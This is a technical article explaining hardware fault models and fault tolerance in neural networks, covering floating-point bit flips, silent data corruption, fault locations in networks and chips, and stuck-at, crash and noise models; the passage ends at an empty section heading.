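# Fault models and fault tolerance in neural networks

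## What is a fault in a neural network, and what does it mean to tolerate one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the network performs a task such as recognising images or continuing a text. It runs on chips, which store its numbers and carry out its arithmetic, and on software, which translates it into instructions for those chips. Fault tolerance is the network's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when the chips or software go wrong. Engineers took up the problem in the late 1980s, when they hoped to build whole networks into analog circuits and silicon wafers, which were certain to contain some defective parts. It has become pressing again in data centres, where thousands of chips work on one computation and a few of them give wrong results without any sign of an error.

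### How a network computes

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x are the inputs, the w the weights, b the bias and y the output. *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) subtracts a threshold instead of adding a bias, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. Older networks mostly use a sigmoid for f, such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any sum s to a value between 0 and 1. Many newer ones use the rectified linear function, which returns s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. Stacking units is useful only if f is nonlinear, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

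In a multilayer perceptron, the classic design, the units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces the network's answer. In an image classifier, for example, it produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Language models also use other operations, but most of their arithmetic is multiplying by weights and adding.

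The weights come from training. The computer runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the discrepancy with a loss function L, and works backwards from the last layer to the first to find how L would change with each weight. This backward calculation is called backpropagation. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

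The learning rate η sets the size of each step. After many steps, training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network goes into operation. A miscalculated product during operation spoils one answer, but during training it can also corrupt the weights, and that damage remains after the fault has gone.

### How a computer stores the numbers

Weights and intermediate values sit in memory as strings of bits, and how much harm a changed bit does depends heavily on its position. A floating-point number has three fields: a sign bit s, an exponent e that sets the scale, and a fraction m that fills in the digits. In the common 32-bit format the value is

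(−1)ˢ × (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127)

with m between 0 and 1. The formula holds for exponents from 1 to 254. The format reserves exponent 0 for zero and very small numbers, and 255 for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
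| 16-bit floating point | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer | top bit counts as −128 | none | none | 127 steps |

A weight of 0.5 in the 32-bit format has exponent 126 and fraction zero. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006, and flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent to 254 and the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number towards zero, while flipping one from 0 to 1 makes it larger. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024), a study of chips built for neural-network arithmetic, reports that flips in high exponent bits do the most damage and that flips from 0 to 1 are worse than the reverse. Most trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and any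 such number has a 0 in the highest exponent position, so a flip there is nearly always from 0 to 1.

Integer formats limit how much a single bit flip can change a weight. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and a separate scale factor converts it into a weight. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 50 represents 0.5. Flipping its top bit gives −78, or −0.78. That is a bad error for a weight, but no single flip can move the integer by more than 128 steps.

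### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms that most of the field uses. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A fault can be dormant, like a broken multiplier that no input has yet used, and it becomes active when it produces an error. That error can cause others as the computation continues, and a failure occurs only if one of them reaches the user.

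Suppose a network classifies pictures as cats or dogs, and a particle strikes the memory cell that holds the highest exponent bit of the 0.5 weight above. The strike is the fault, and the resulting weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ is the error. Suppose this weight connects a hidden unit to the "dog" score. If a picture leaves that unit at zero, the weight is multiplied by zero and the answer is unaffected, so the error is masked. If a picture of a cat brings the unit to 0.8, the "dog" score rises by about 1.4 × 10³⁸ and the network classifies the cat as a dog, which is a failure. If that picture had shown a dog, the answer would have been right even though the score was just as absurd.

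According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error causes a failure depends on the system's redundancy and on whether the system ever uses the wrong value. Designers add some redundancy on purpose, but almost any system also has some they did not intend, which can stop errors from causing failures too. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) observe in *When Neurons Fail* that neural networks rarely have only the minimum number of units their task requires. A network with the minimum could not lose a single unit without missing its required accuracy.

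The chain repeats from level to level, because the failure of a component is a fault for the system around it. For a memory designer, the strike is the fault and the wrong word the memory returns is a failure. Someone who studies only the network may treat that wrong word as the fault. For this reason, *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024), a review of 85 publications, separates the fault model, which describes the hardware, from the error model, which describes the effect at the level under study. Work that assumes no particular hardware can describe only the changed value, so it tends to merge the two models.

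### Kinds of fault

A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes at the same place, often with temperature, voltage or load. A transient fault occurs once, and the standard example is a particle strike. The error can outlast the fault because the memory cell keeps the wrong weight until something rewrites it, and every classification in the meantime uses that weight. Loading a clean copy of the weights corrects this error, but not one caused by a stuck cell.

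Authors use "transient" and "intermittent" differently. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) separates the two as described above, whereas Avižienis and colleagues group transient physical faults with design faults that are hard to reproduce and call them all intermittent. Meta (2025) classifies load-dependent faults in its data-centre hardware as transient. Figures for "transient faults" from different sources may therefore cover different events.

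Faults can also originate in hardware, as physical defects and disturbances, or in software, as mistakes in programs, including the compilers and libraries the network depends on. Running the network on two chips of the same design and comparing the results exposes many hardware faults, because the chips seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. If a software bug acts consistently, however, both copies of the program will produce the same wrong answer, and the comparison will miss it. Avižienis and colleagues explain that the copies need separate designs to deal with such faults.

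Neither kind of fault includes the ordinary mistakes of a fault-free network. A classifier that is right on 95 per cent of its test images gets the other 5 per cent wrong even when every stored bit and every multiplication is correct. Research on hardware faults takes this as the baseline. Bolchini and colleagues explicitly assume that the network is already as accurate as its designers could make it and that the input is genuine. They avoid the word "reliability" because in artificial intelligence it often means giving correct answers in general. Kulakov and colleagues similarly distinguish fault tolerance from robustness, the ability to cope with noisy input, which gives little indication of how a network will behave when one of its connections breaks.

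### Silent data corruption

In the cat example, the program finished and returned an ordinary answer, with no sign of failure. This matches the definition of silent data corruption in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025): an application ends normally, with no indication of error, but its outputs differ from those of an error-free run. The idea is old and used to go by names such as "undetected errors". Designers of large distributed systems often assume instead that faulty hardware will make a program crash or hang.

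Silent data corruption is an outcome that many kinds of fault can cause. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) lists hardware faults, radiation and software bugs as causes. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces the intermittent and permanent cases to ageing circuits, hidden defects in the silicon, and chips run at aggressive voltages and frequencies.

Mitra and colleagues, who worked with Google's machines, estimate that about 1,000 chips in every million silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The count ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. Meta reports a similar rate of one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of radiation-induced bit flips. The agreement between two separate fleets makes the figure fairly credible, and Google's figure is a lower bound because tests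 find only some of the defective chips. A defective chip produces errors repeatedly but not on every run, because its internal state and electrical conditions change. Among processors already known to be defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one in about 1,200 hours, so an hour's test of such a chip would most likely find nothing.

Whether a fault causes silent data corruption in a neural network depends on what counts as the output. A fault that changes a score in the seventh decimal place but leaves the predicted class the same is silent data corruption if "output" means the exact scores, but not if it means the class. Two studies of the same faults can report very different rates only because they define the output differently.

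### What it means to tolerate a fault

Researchers cannot examine everything that might go wrong in a chip, so each study uses a fault model to define which faults it considers. The model specifies the location of the fault, its manifestation (the change in value there), its timing, and the number of faults present together. For example, "one weight in the hidden layer reads as zero from the start of operation" specifies all four. The number of faults matters because a network with 1,000 weights has 1,000 possible single faults of this type but 499,500 pairs, and Kulakov and colleagues warn that adding up the effects of single faults does not give the effect of several at once.

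With the faults fixed, tolerance has a precise meaning. Let F(x) be the output of the healthy network for input x, and F_φ(x) its output when the fault or combination of faults φ is present. The network tolerates a set of faults Φ on a set of inputs X, within a bound ε, if

|F_φ(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every φ in Φ and every x in X.

For a classifier, the bound can come from the scores. If the top two are 2.0 and 1.4, each can change by anything less than 0.3 and the first will still be higher. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui instead measure error relative to the ideal function that the network approximates. Their network starts within ε′ of that function and tolerates N faulty units if, whichever N fail, it stays within a looser limit ε. The difference ε − ε′ is the additional error that faults are allowed to cause. The two measures can give different results, since a fault may by chance push an output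 closer to the right answer.

A claim of fault tolerance has no definite meaning unless it specifies the set of faults. In a case from El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, a network has one hidden layer whose units send values between 0 and 1. A unit that stops and sends 0 changes the output by at most the size of its outgoing weight. If the largest such weight is 0.01 and the output can change by up to 0.05 before the network fails, any five units can stop. But if a faulty unit in the same network can send a value of any size, it can push the output anywhere, and no network tolerates even one such unit. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* (1989) had already found that the degree of tolerance in Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recall them, is "very sensitive to the assumed physical fault model".

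A definition of fault tolerance also needs to specify how deviation is measured. The thesis *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks* considers both the maximum deviation and the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large deviations. The same fault can be large by one measure and small by the other. If a fault shifts the output by 1 on a single input out of 10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the maximum deviation is 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01.

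Tolerance is complete when the inequality holds for all the stated faults and inputs, and partial when it holds for only some of them; the share for which it holds is one meaning of "coverage". Either kind can be operational, meaning the trained network keeps working with the fault in place and without intervention. Relearning instead involves retraining the damaged network so that its healthy parts take over, which requires time, data and knowledge that a fault exists. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, relearning is closer to maintenance, which involves an outside agent, than to tolerance. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui exclude it because critical applications cannot stop for retraining. Relearning may also be only partly effective. In Piuri's simulations, it reduced the effect of a fault but generally left an error too large to neglect.

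A network degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually as faults accumulate, whereas a conventional program might fail at once. A network can degrade gracefully without being fault tolerant, and vice versa, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. A network that loses one percentage point of accuracy with each dead unit degrades gracefully, but if its task allows a loss of only half a point, it does not tolerate even one dead unit. Another network may stay within its allowed loss for ten faults and fail abruptly at the eleventh.

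## Where in a neural network can a fault occur?

A fault model needs a list of fault locations, which can come from either the network's mathematical definition or the parts of an actual chip. The mathematical list applies whatever hardware runs the network. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* similarly distinguishes an application level, where the network is software independent of any technology, from a hardware level, which includes the device. The mathematical list is much easier to produce, but one defect in a chip can correspond to thousands of its entries, and some defects correspond to none.

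### Going through the definition

The formula for a single unit, y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), contains most of the entries in an abstract list of fault locations, because each value in it can be wrong and each operation can give a wrong result. An analyst can build the list by checking whether each input, weight, product, bias, sum and nonlinear function can fail, and noting what a wrong value there would reach. Connections need separate entries because a correct value can be corrupted between units.

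Take a multilayer perceptron that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, then 100 hidden units and 10 output units.

| Location | Number | What a wrong value reaches directly |
|---|---|---|
| Network input | 784 | all 100 hidden units |
| Value arriving over one connection | 79,400 | one unit |
| Weight | 79,400 | one unit |
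| Product of weight and input | 79,400 | one unit |
| Bias | 110 | one unit |
| Sum | 110 | one unit |
| Result of the nonlinear function | 110 | all 10 output units, or the answer itself |

That makes 239,314 locations. About a third are stored weights and biases. The table lists input values both at their source and at the end of each connection because a fault at the output of a unit affects every unit in the next layer, but a fault at the input of one multiplication affects only the unit that multiplication belongs to. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of how an attacker could discover a network's weights by causing faults, describes this difference.

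Few studies use the whole list. *FTT-NAS* (2020), which describes an automated search for network designs that withstand faults, divides faults into those in weights and those in features (the values that layers pass on). *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019) allows only one wrong weight or bias at a time. *SpikeFI* (2024) presents a tool for spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It treats neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) as failing independently.

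Bolt (1992) asked in a University of York thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks*, whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant. The answer can depend on which fault locations are considered, since a network could survive an error in any single weight but fail when one hidden unit is faulty.

### Errors that look the same from outside

A long list can contain entries that no observer of the network could tell apart. Piuri reduces the possibilities for a multilayer perceptron to four classes of what he calls behavioural errors, meaning errors described by how a unit behaves and not by what has broken:

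- (a) an unexpected value on an input signal, which can come from a fault in the sending unit, from faulty wiring or from external noise
- (b) an error in a weight or in the multiplication of that weight by its input
- (c) an error in the sum
- (d) an error in the nonlinear function

Faults in weights and in multiplications belong to the same class because they can't be distinguished without details of the hardware. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its input is 0.8, so the product should be 0.4, but the unit receives 0.6. The weight may have changed to 0.75, or the multiplier may have added 0.2 to the correct product. The sum, the unit's output and the network's answer are the same in both cases.

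A series of inputs can sometimes distinguish a wrong weight from a faulty multiplier. If the next input is 0, the wrong weight still gives the correct product of 0, while a multiplier that always adds 0.2 gives 0.2. Reloading the weights also repairs only the wrong weight. The two faults can therefore be treated as one to calculate the effect of a given wrong product, but not to predict when the product will be wrong or decide how to repair it.

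Piuri also treats class (d) as equivalent to class (a), since a wrong result from the nonlinear function is a wrong input for the next layer. But not every class (a) fault is equivalent to a class (d) fault. *SNIFF* points out that a fault in the nonlinear function sends the same wrong value to every unit that receives its output, while a broken wire may affect only one. Piuri keeps errors in the sum as a separate class because they can shift the unit's operating point further than an error on one connection, and so are less likely to disappear in the nonlinear function.

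For his simulations, Piuri shortened the list again, to errors on a single connection and errors of a whole unit. He considered a faulty unit's position within its layer irrelevant, so he varied only the layer. The units in a fully connected layer are interchangeable before training, but afterwards they have different weights, and losing one may matter far more than losing another. A test that picks one unit per layer can therefore miss the worst case.

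### From the network to the wafer

Predicting which of these errors will actually happen requires examining the hardware. The Oregon Graduate Center faced this problem in the 1980s, when it planned to build neural networks on whole silicon wafers. A wafer is a disc that manufacturers normally cut into separate chips so they can discard the defective ones. A network that occupies the whole wafer has to work despite the wafer's defects.

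May and Hammerstrom (1988), in *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, describe FltSim, a program that predicts the effects of those defects. It uses two graphs. The n-graph represents the abstract network's units and connections, and the p-graph represents the hardware, a grid of processors joined by buses (shared wires that carry messages). The n-graph is normally much larger, so each processor does the work of many units in turn. A single processor could run the whole network, but slowly, while giving each unit its own processor would take up far more silicon.

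FltSim works in four steps. It first builds a block plan of the wafer from a description of the architecture and the estimated size of each circuit. Next it scatters defects over the plan, in clusters, as they occur on real wafers. It then assigns each defect inside a processor to a circuit block at random, with a probability that depends on area:

P(block) = area of the block / area of the processor

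Finally, it works out which parts of the n-graph depend on that block and marks them as faulty. It can mark four kinds of entry: a unit's output, the weighted sum of a unit's inputs (called a "site"), a link and a weight. A separate simulator can then run the damaged network.

The area rule gives each location a probability of a fault, whereas the abstract list of weights and sums gives no reason to expect one to fail more often than another. On a wafer, a circuit that takes up 90 per cent of a processor receives about 90 per cent of its defects.

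May and Hammerstrom tried the program on a network with three layers of 128 units, spread over 8 processors with 48 units each. The largest block by far was the digital-to-analog converter, which multiplied inputs by weights. The control circuits came second, with 6 per cent of the processor. Since the estimated sizes of both looked too large, they also simulated versions in which one or the other had no area and so received no defects. The averages were as follows:

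| Version | Runs | Defects on the wafer | Faulty sums | Faulty outgoing links | Faulty weights | All faults in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated sizes | 5 | 123 | 92 | 22,582 | 2,468 | 25,144 |
| Converter at zero | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16,473 | 1,229 | 17,703 |
| Control at zero | 12 | 123 | 102 | 21 | 1,029 | 1,153 |

With the estimated sizes, each defect caused about 200 network faults on average. About 108 of the 123 defects fell in the converters, where they corrupted 92 sums and had little other effect. About 8 fell in the control circuits, and these caused around 90 per cent of all the faults. A control defect stops every unit on its processor from sending, so with 48 units that each send to 128 others, it can remove 6,144 links. When the control circuits were given no area, the wafer had just as many defects, but the number of network faults fell by a factor of more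 than 20.

The exact figures deserve little weight because no hardware existed yet, the runs were few, and the program was designed to assume the worst when a defect's effect was uncertain. May and Hammerstrom could check the program only by working through several faults by hand. But even if the guessed areas are wrong, a fault in a part that serves 6,144 links can damage all of them.

### One shared part, many locations

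The same thing happens with an ordinary multiplier. The perceptron for handwritten digits needs 78,400 multiplications between its inputs and its hidden units, but a chip doesn't need a separate multiplier for each. Suppose a chip has 100 multipliers, one for each hidden unit. A faulty multiplier then computes all 784 products of one unit, and the other 99 units are unaffected. If the chip instead has 784 multipliers, one for each pixel, a faulty one computes a single product in each of the 100 hidden units. The same defect in the same network is therefore concentrated in one unit on the first chip and spread thinly over the whole layer on the second, and a fault model that allows only one wrong weight at a time represents neither case.

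Piuri examined several published designs at this level. In analog circuits with a separate component for each operation, physical faults correspond one to one with the behavioural errors he defines. Digital designs generally reuse components, and the correspondence depends on how the components are reused.

| Design | Faulty part | Effect on the abstract network |
|---|---|---|
| Analog, one component per operation | one multiplier | one connection |
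| Systolic array, one node per unit, with values handed from node to node | one word of weight memory, or the multiplier | one whole unit |
| Systolic array | link that carries inputs along a layer | wrong inputs for every unit in the layer |
| Rectangular array, one row of cells per unit | one cell | the sum of one unit |
| Array of cells joined by switched buses | one word of weight memory | one weight |
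| Array of cells joined by switched buses | input bus | all connections from one group of units to another |
| Array of cells joined by switched buses | output bus | every unit that sends over it |

A faulty word of weight memory damages a single weight in the bus-based design but, in Piuri's analysis, a whole unit in the systolic array. In the rectangular array, by contrast, several faulty cells in one row still produce only one wrong sum. Piuri judges the rectangular array highly robust because only a failure of the power supply or the synchronisation signals, which every digital design depends on, would be catastrophic for the computation.

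A narrow bus sends a long message in several pieces over the same wires, so one broken wire corrupts the same bit position in every piece. FltSim models this effect in detail. The planned wafer also had a tree of buses for broadcasting. A fault in a branch on the sending side corrupts messages from all the processors below it, and a fault on the receiving side corrupts messages to all of them. Branches near the top are the most likely to contain a defect because they are the longest and have the largest amplifying circuits, and they also carry the most traffic. The experiment with 384 units did not use the broadcast tree, so its results do not account for this risk.

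### What the abstract list leaves out

Every fault described so far produces a wrong value somewhere in the formula for a unit. But the formula has no symbol for the circuit that decides which multiplication comes next or which memory cell to read. A fault in addressing can fetch the wrong weight even when every stored weight is correct. In FltSim, a message consists of a unit's output and an address, so a wrong address misdirects a correct output. For this reason, May and Hammerstrom ranked faults in the address above faults in the data. They ranked lost messages higher still. When the signal that confirms a transfer fails, the receiving unit keeps its old value. They had to add a "no change" fault to represent this, because holding individual bits at 0 or 1 could not reproduce it.

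*FTT-NAS* explicitly excludes faults in the control units and in other chips of the system. It stays at the application level because simulating logic gates during a search over thousands of network designs would be far too slow. *SpikeFI* also trades hardware detail for speed, but it lets users add any hardware fault for which they can derive a formula. This covers many faults, including those in a shared multiplier, provided someone first works out which values the multiplier affects. It is less useful for a control fault that stops the program, because there is then no output for a formula to describe.

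Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks, contain many such shared parts. They execute instructions in groups of 32 parallel threads called warps. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) draws on circuit simulations in which a single fault in a shared part, such as the scheduler that issues instructions, could affect the output of all the threads in a warp. If each thread were computing one hidden unit of the digit classifier, one fault could spoil 32 of its 100 hidden units. The researchers modified an existing tool so that one injected fault changes the results of a whole warp. This method captures the effect of shared parts without simulating the entire chip, but it still depends on circuit simulations to show which values go wrong together.

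The abstract list of locations is adequate for a bit flip in weight memory, because the altered bit corresponds directly to the altered weight. It is misleading for faults in a chip's logic unless it also includes the groups of locations that share a part. May and Hammerstrom thought even an approximate mapping from hardware was much better than placing random faults in the network, and their own control circuits support this view.

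### How many locations there are

Even the simplest list, the bits of the stored parameters, grows quickly. Borralho, Fontes and colleagues, in *A Matlab Tool for Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance*, give the number of weights and biases in a layered network as

N = (I + 1)K₁ + (K₁ + 1)K₂ + … + (Kₙ + 1)O

where I is the number of inputs, the K are the numbers of units in the hidden layers, and O is the number of outputs. Each "+ 1" accounts for a bias. For the digit classifier this gives 785 × 100 + 101 × 10 = 79,510 parameters. At 32 bits each, there are 2,544,320 places where a single bit can flip. The number of pairs among n locations is n(n − 1)/2, which is about 3.2 trillion here.

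The number of calculations needed to test every fault also depends on the number of inputs. Borralho and colleagues test each fault at every combination of the inputs' lowest and highest values, which requires calculating the output (N + 1) × 2ᴵ times. Their smallest example has two inputs and nine parameters and needs 40 calculations. With 784 inputs, the number of combinations alone is about 10²³⁶, so nobody can test an image classifier this way, and testers have to use a set of example images instead.

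With 10,000 images, testing every single-bit flip in the digit classifier takes about 25 billion runs of the network, or 2 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. A chip that sustained 100 trillion multiplications per second would finish in about 20 seconds. Testing every pair of flips would take the same chip about ten months, so a complete test of a small network is practical for single flips but not for combinations.

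Large models have too many bits to test exhaustively, even for single flips. A language model with 27 billion 16-bit parameters has 432 billion bit locations. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly 27 billion multiplications. If each test produced one token from one prompt, the chip above would need nearly four years to try every flip once. Researchers therefore test a sample of the locations and estimate the effects of flips in the rest.

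These counts include only stored parameters. Faults can also occur in products, sums and the intermediate values that a language model keeps for earlier parts of a text, as well as in the chip's registers and control circuits, whose number cannot be calculated from the network alone. Each location can have many different transient faults, because a bit flip in a register during one multiplication is a different event from the same flip a moment later.

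### Locations that exist only in training

Most of the lists above describe a trained network. Piuri starts with a network that has completed its training without error, and *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* explicitly assumes that faults occur only during classification. But Kulakov and colleagues analyse the learning phase as well as the operational phase.

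Training adds locations where a fault can occur because it computes and stores more. Backpropagation needs each layer's outputs again on the way back, so they stay in memory much longer than in operation, where the computer can discard them once the next layer has used them. Training also computes a gradient for every parameter, the ∂L/∂w of the training rule. Many training programs replace plain gradient descent with Adam, which keeps two more numbers per parameter, a running average of the gradient and one of its square. These averages are called optimizer state. When several chips train one model together, faults can also occur in the links over which they combine their gradients.

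In a common arrangement for training large models, each parameter takes up 128 bits: 16 for the weight used in the calculation, 16 for its gradient, 32 for a more precise copy of the weight and 32 for each of the two averages. The model with 27 billion parameters then has about 3.5 trillion single-bit locations, not counting intermediate values. This is eight times as many as in operation, when each parameter takes up 16 bits.

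These locations differ in how long they hold a wrong value. The program computes a new gradient at every step, so an error in the old one lasts only through its effect on the weights and the averages. With Adam's usual settings, an error in the average of the gradient halves about every 7 steps, and an error in the average of the squared gradient halves about every 700.

Circuits used only for training can also fail. On the Oregon wafer, each processor had learning circuits that calculated new weights, and a defect in them corrupted every weight they updated, up to 6,144. In the runs with the estimated block sizes, such defects occurred less than once per wafer on average, yet they caused nearly all of the 2,468 faulty weights. Loading already trained weights and leaving these circuits off would have avoided almost all of that damage.

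## How is the effect of a hardware fault on a value modelled?

A fault model describes each effect of a fault as a rule that turns the correct value into a wrong one. In the formulas here, w and w′ are the correct and faulty values of a weight, and y and y′ are the correct and faulty outputs of a unit. Real defects can affect a circuit's voltages in complicated ways, so researchers use rules that are simple enough to simulate, each of which omits some of the real behaviour.

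### Weights that stick

The simplest rule is w′ = 0. It represents a broken connection, which carries no current in an analog circuit and so adds nothing to the unit's sum. The error in the sum is the size of the missing term, wx. The rule does not cover breaks that leave a wire floating at some other voltage, or connections that contribute too much to the sum.

A short circuit to the power supply can instead drive a stored weight to the end of its range. This is modelled as w′ = +W or w′ = −W, where W is the largest magnitude the hardware can hold. Phatak and Koren (1995) used this model in their work on redundancy. The fault is much more severe than a weight stuck at zero. If W is 1, the correct weight is 0.1 and the input is 0.8, setting the weight to zero changes the sum by 0.08, but setting it to −1 changes the sum by 0.88. The model leaves out every value between the extremes, and it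 works best when W has an obvious physical meaning. In 32-bit floating point, W would be 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far larger than any trained weight.

The stuck-at fault began as a way to model faults in logic gates, as Azam, Dall'Ora and colleagues explain in *Investigation on Realistic Stuck-on/off Defects to Complement IEEE P2427 Draft Standard*. Engineers did not derive it from examining broken chips. A wire in a digital circuit carries either 0 or 1, so it can stick at only two values. In an analog circuit, even a slight variation can cause deviations of many different sizes, so a stuck-at model may fit poorly.

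### Units that stick, stop or send anything

A whole unit can stick at its lowest or highest output, y′ = y_min or y′ = y_max, when its circuit no longer responds to its inputs. For a sigmoid that ranges from 0 to 1, y_min is 0 and y_max is 1. A rectified linear unit has no highest output, so y_max has to come from the number format or the circuit.

A unit can also stop sending. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call this a crash and assume that the other units then read its output as zero, y′ = 0, which has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. With a sigmoid that ranges from 0 to 1, a crash is identical to sticking low. But Piuri uses a sigmoid that ranges from −1 to 1, so a unit stuck low sends −1, which disturbs the next layer far more than an output of zero would. The crash model also assumes that the receiving hardware treats a missing message as zero. On the wafer that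 May and Hammerstrom simulated, a receiver that got no new value kept the old one, so a crashed unit could go on contributing an outdated 1.

The most general rule allows a faulty unit to send any value y′ with |y′| ≤ C. Such a unit is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in the worst possible way. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui justify the limit C by noting that a biological synapse can carry only so much charge. On a chip, the limit would come from the supply voltage or the number format. The rule covers stuck and crashed units as special cases, provided their values stay within C, but it doesn't specify which values are likely. *Resiliency Approaches in Convolutional, Photonic, and Spiking Neural Networks* (Bosio, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) lists stuck bits in weights and crashed or Byzantine units among the most common models for image-recognition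 networks.

### Noise

Many disturbances shift a value slightly rather than holding it at a constant. Additive noise, w′ = w + ε, changes all weights by similar amounts, whereas multiplicative noise, w′ = w(1 + ε), changes them in proportion to their size. The term ε is a random number, often drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With ε = 0.05, weights of 0.5 and 0.01 become 0.55 and 0.06 under additive noise, and 0.525 and 0.0105 under multiplicative noise.

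*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) models rounding errors as additive noise and errors in memory that runs at reduced voltage as multiplicative noise. In tests on an image generator, multiplicative noise gave a signal-to-noise ratio about 22 decibels higher than additive noise, or roughly 160 times less squared error in the images. Whether the noise was additive or multiplicative mattered more than whether ε was Gaussian or had some other smooth distribution.

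In analog chips, much of the noise comes from manufacturing, which leaves slight differences between transistors that should be identical. *Fault-tolerant training of neural networks in the presence of MOS transistor mismatches* models the resulting variations at a circuit's outputs. An ε that represents mismatch is fixed when the chip is made, while thermal noise changes from moment to moment. If a simulation draws a new ε for every input, the errors average out over many inputs, which they would not do on a mismatched chip.

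### Flipped bits

Faults in digital memory usually change individual bits of a number. A particle strike flips a bit b to b′ = 1 − b, and the size of the error depends on what that bit represents. A defective cell can instead hold a bit at 0 or 1 whatever the program writes there. Bosio and colleagues note that researchers usually implement such stuck bits as flips. Unlike a flip, however, a stuck bit causes no error while its correct value matches the stuck value. The highest exponent bit of a trained weight is nearly always 0, so sticking it at 0 almost never changes the weight, while sticking it at 1 is almost always disastrous. Mubarik and colleagues found this asymmetry in their tests of exponent bits.

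Each field of a floating-point number has its own rule. Flipping the sign bit multiplies the value by −1. Flipping fraction bits changes the value by less than its own size, even if all of them flip, as *RangeGuard* (2026) shows for the bfloat16 format. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the lowest, multiplies or divides the value by

2^(2ʲ)

unless the old or new exponent is one of those reserved for special values. For bit 0 the factor is 2, for bit 4 it is 65,536, and for bit 7 it is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The table applies these rules to a weight of 0.5.

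| Flipped bit | 32-bit floating point | bfloat16 | 16-bit half precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.504 | 0.5005 |

A flip does less damage in half precision because the exponent has 5 bits instead of 8. The stored exponent of 0.5 is 14, or 01110 in binary, and flipping the first digit gives 11110, or 30. The value becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. That is still far too large for a weight, but it is about 5 × 10³³ times smaller than the result in the other two formats. A weight of exactly 1 would become infinity in all three formats, because the same flip would fill its exponent with ones.

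An 8-bit integer format with a scale of 1/128 stores a weight of 0.5 as 64, or 01000000. Flipping the sign bit gives −64, which represents −0.5. Flipping the next bit gives 0. The other six bits are all 0, and flipping one of them adds between 1/128 and 1/4. No combination of flips can take the weight outside the range from −1 to 127/128.

The number format therefore limits the harm before the network's own tolerance has any effect. According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), the worst error grows like 2^B in an integer with B bits and like 2^(2^E) in a floating-point number with E exponent bits, so each additional exponent bit roughly squares the worst factor. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports a test in which electromagnetic pulses disturbed network weights stored on an embedded device. The range of the weights widened by a factor of about 10³⁹ in 32-bit floating point and about 10⁶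 in half precision, while weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers stayed within the limits set by their scale.

That protection depends on the scale being correct, and the scale is often a floating-point number. *From Arithmetic to Logic* models the error from a fault in the scale as growing doubly exponentially, like the error from a fault in a floating-point weight. If the scale is 1/128, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, and its highest exponent bit flips, the stored 64 represents 1.7 × 10³⁸ instead of 0.5, and every other weight that shares the scale is multiplied by the same factor.

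### Which bits matter in practice

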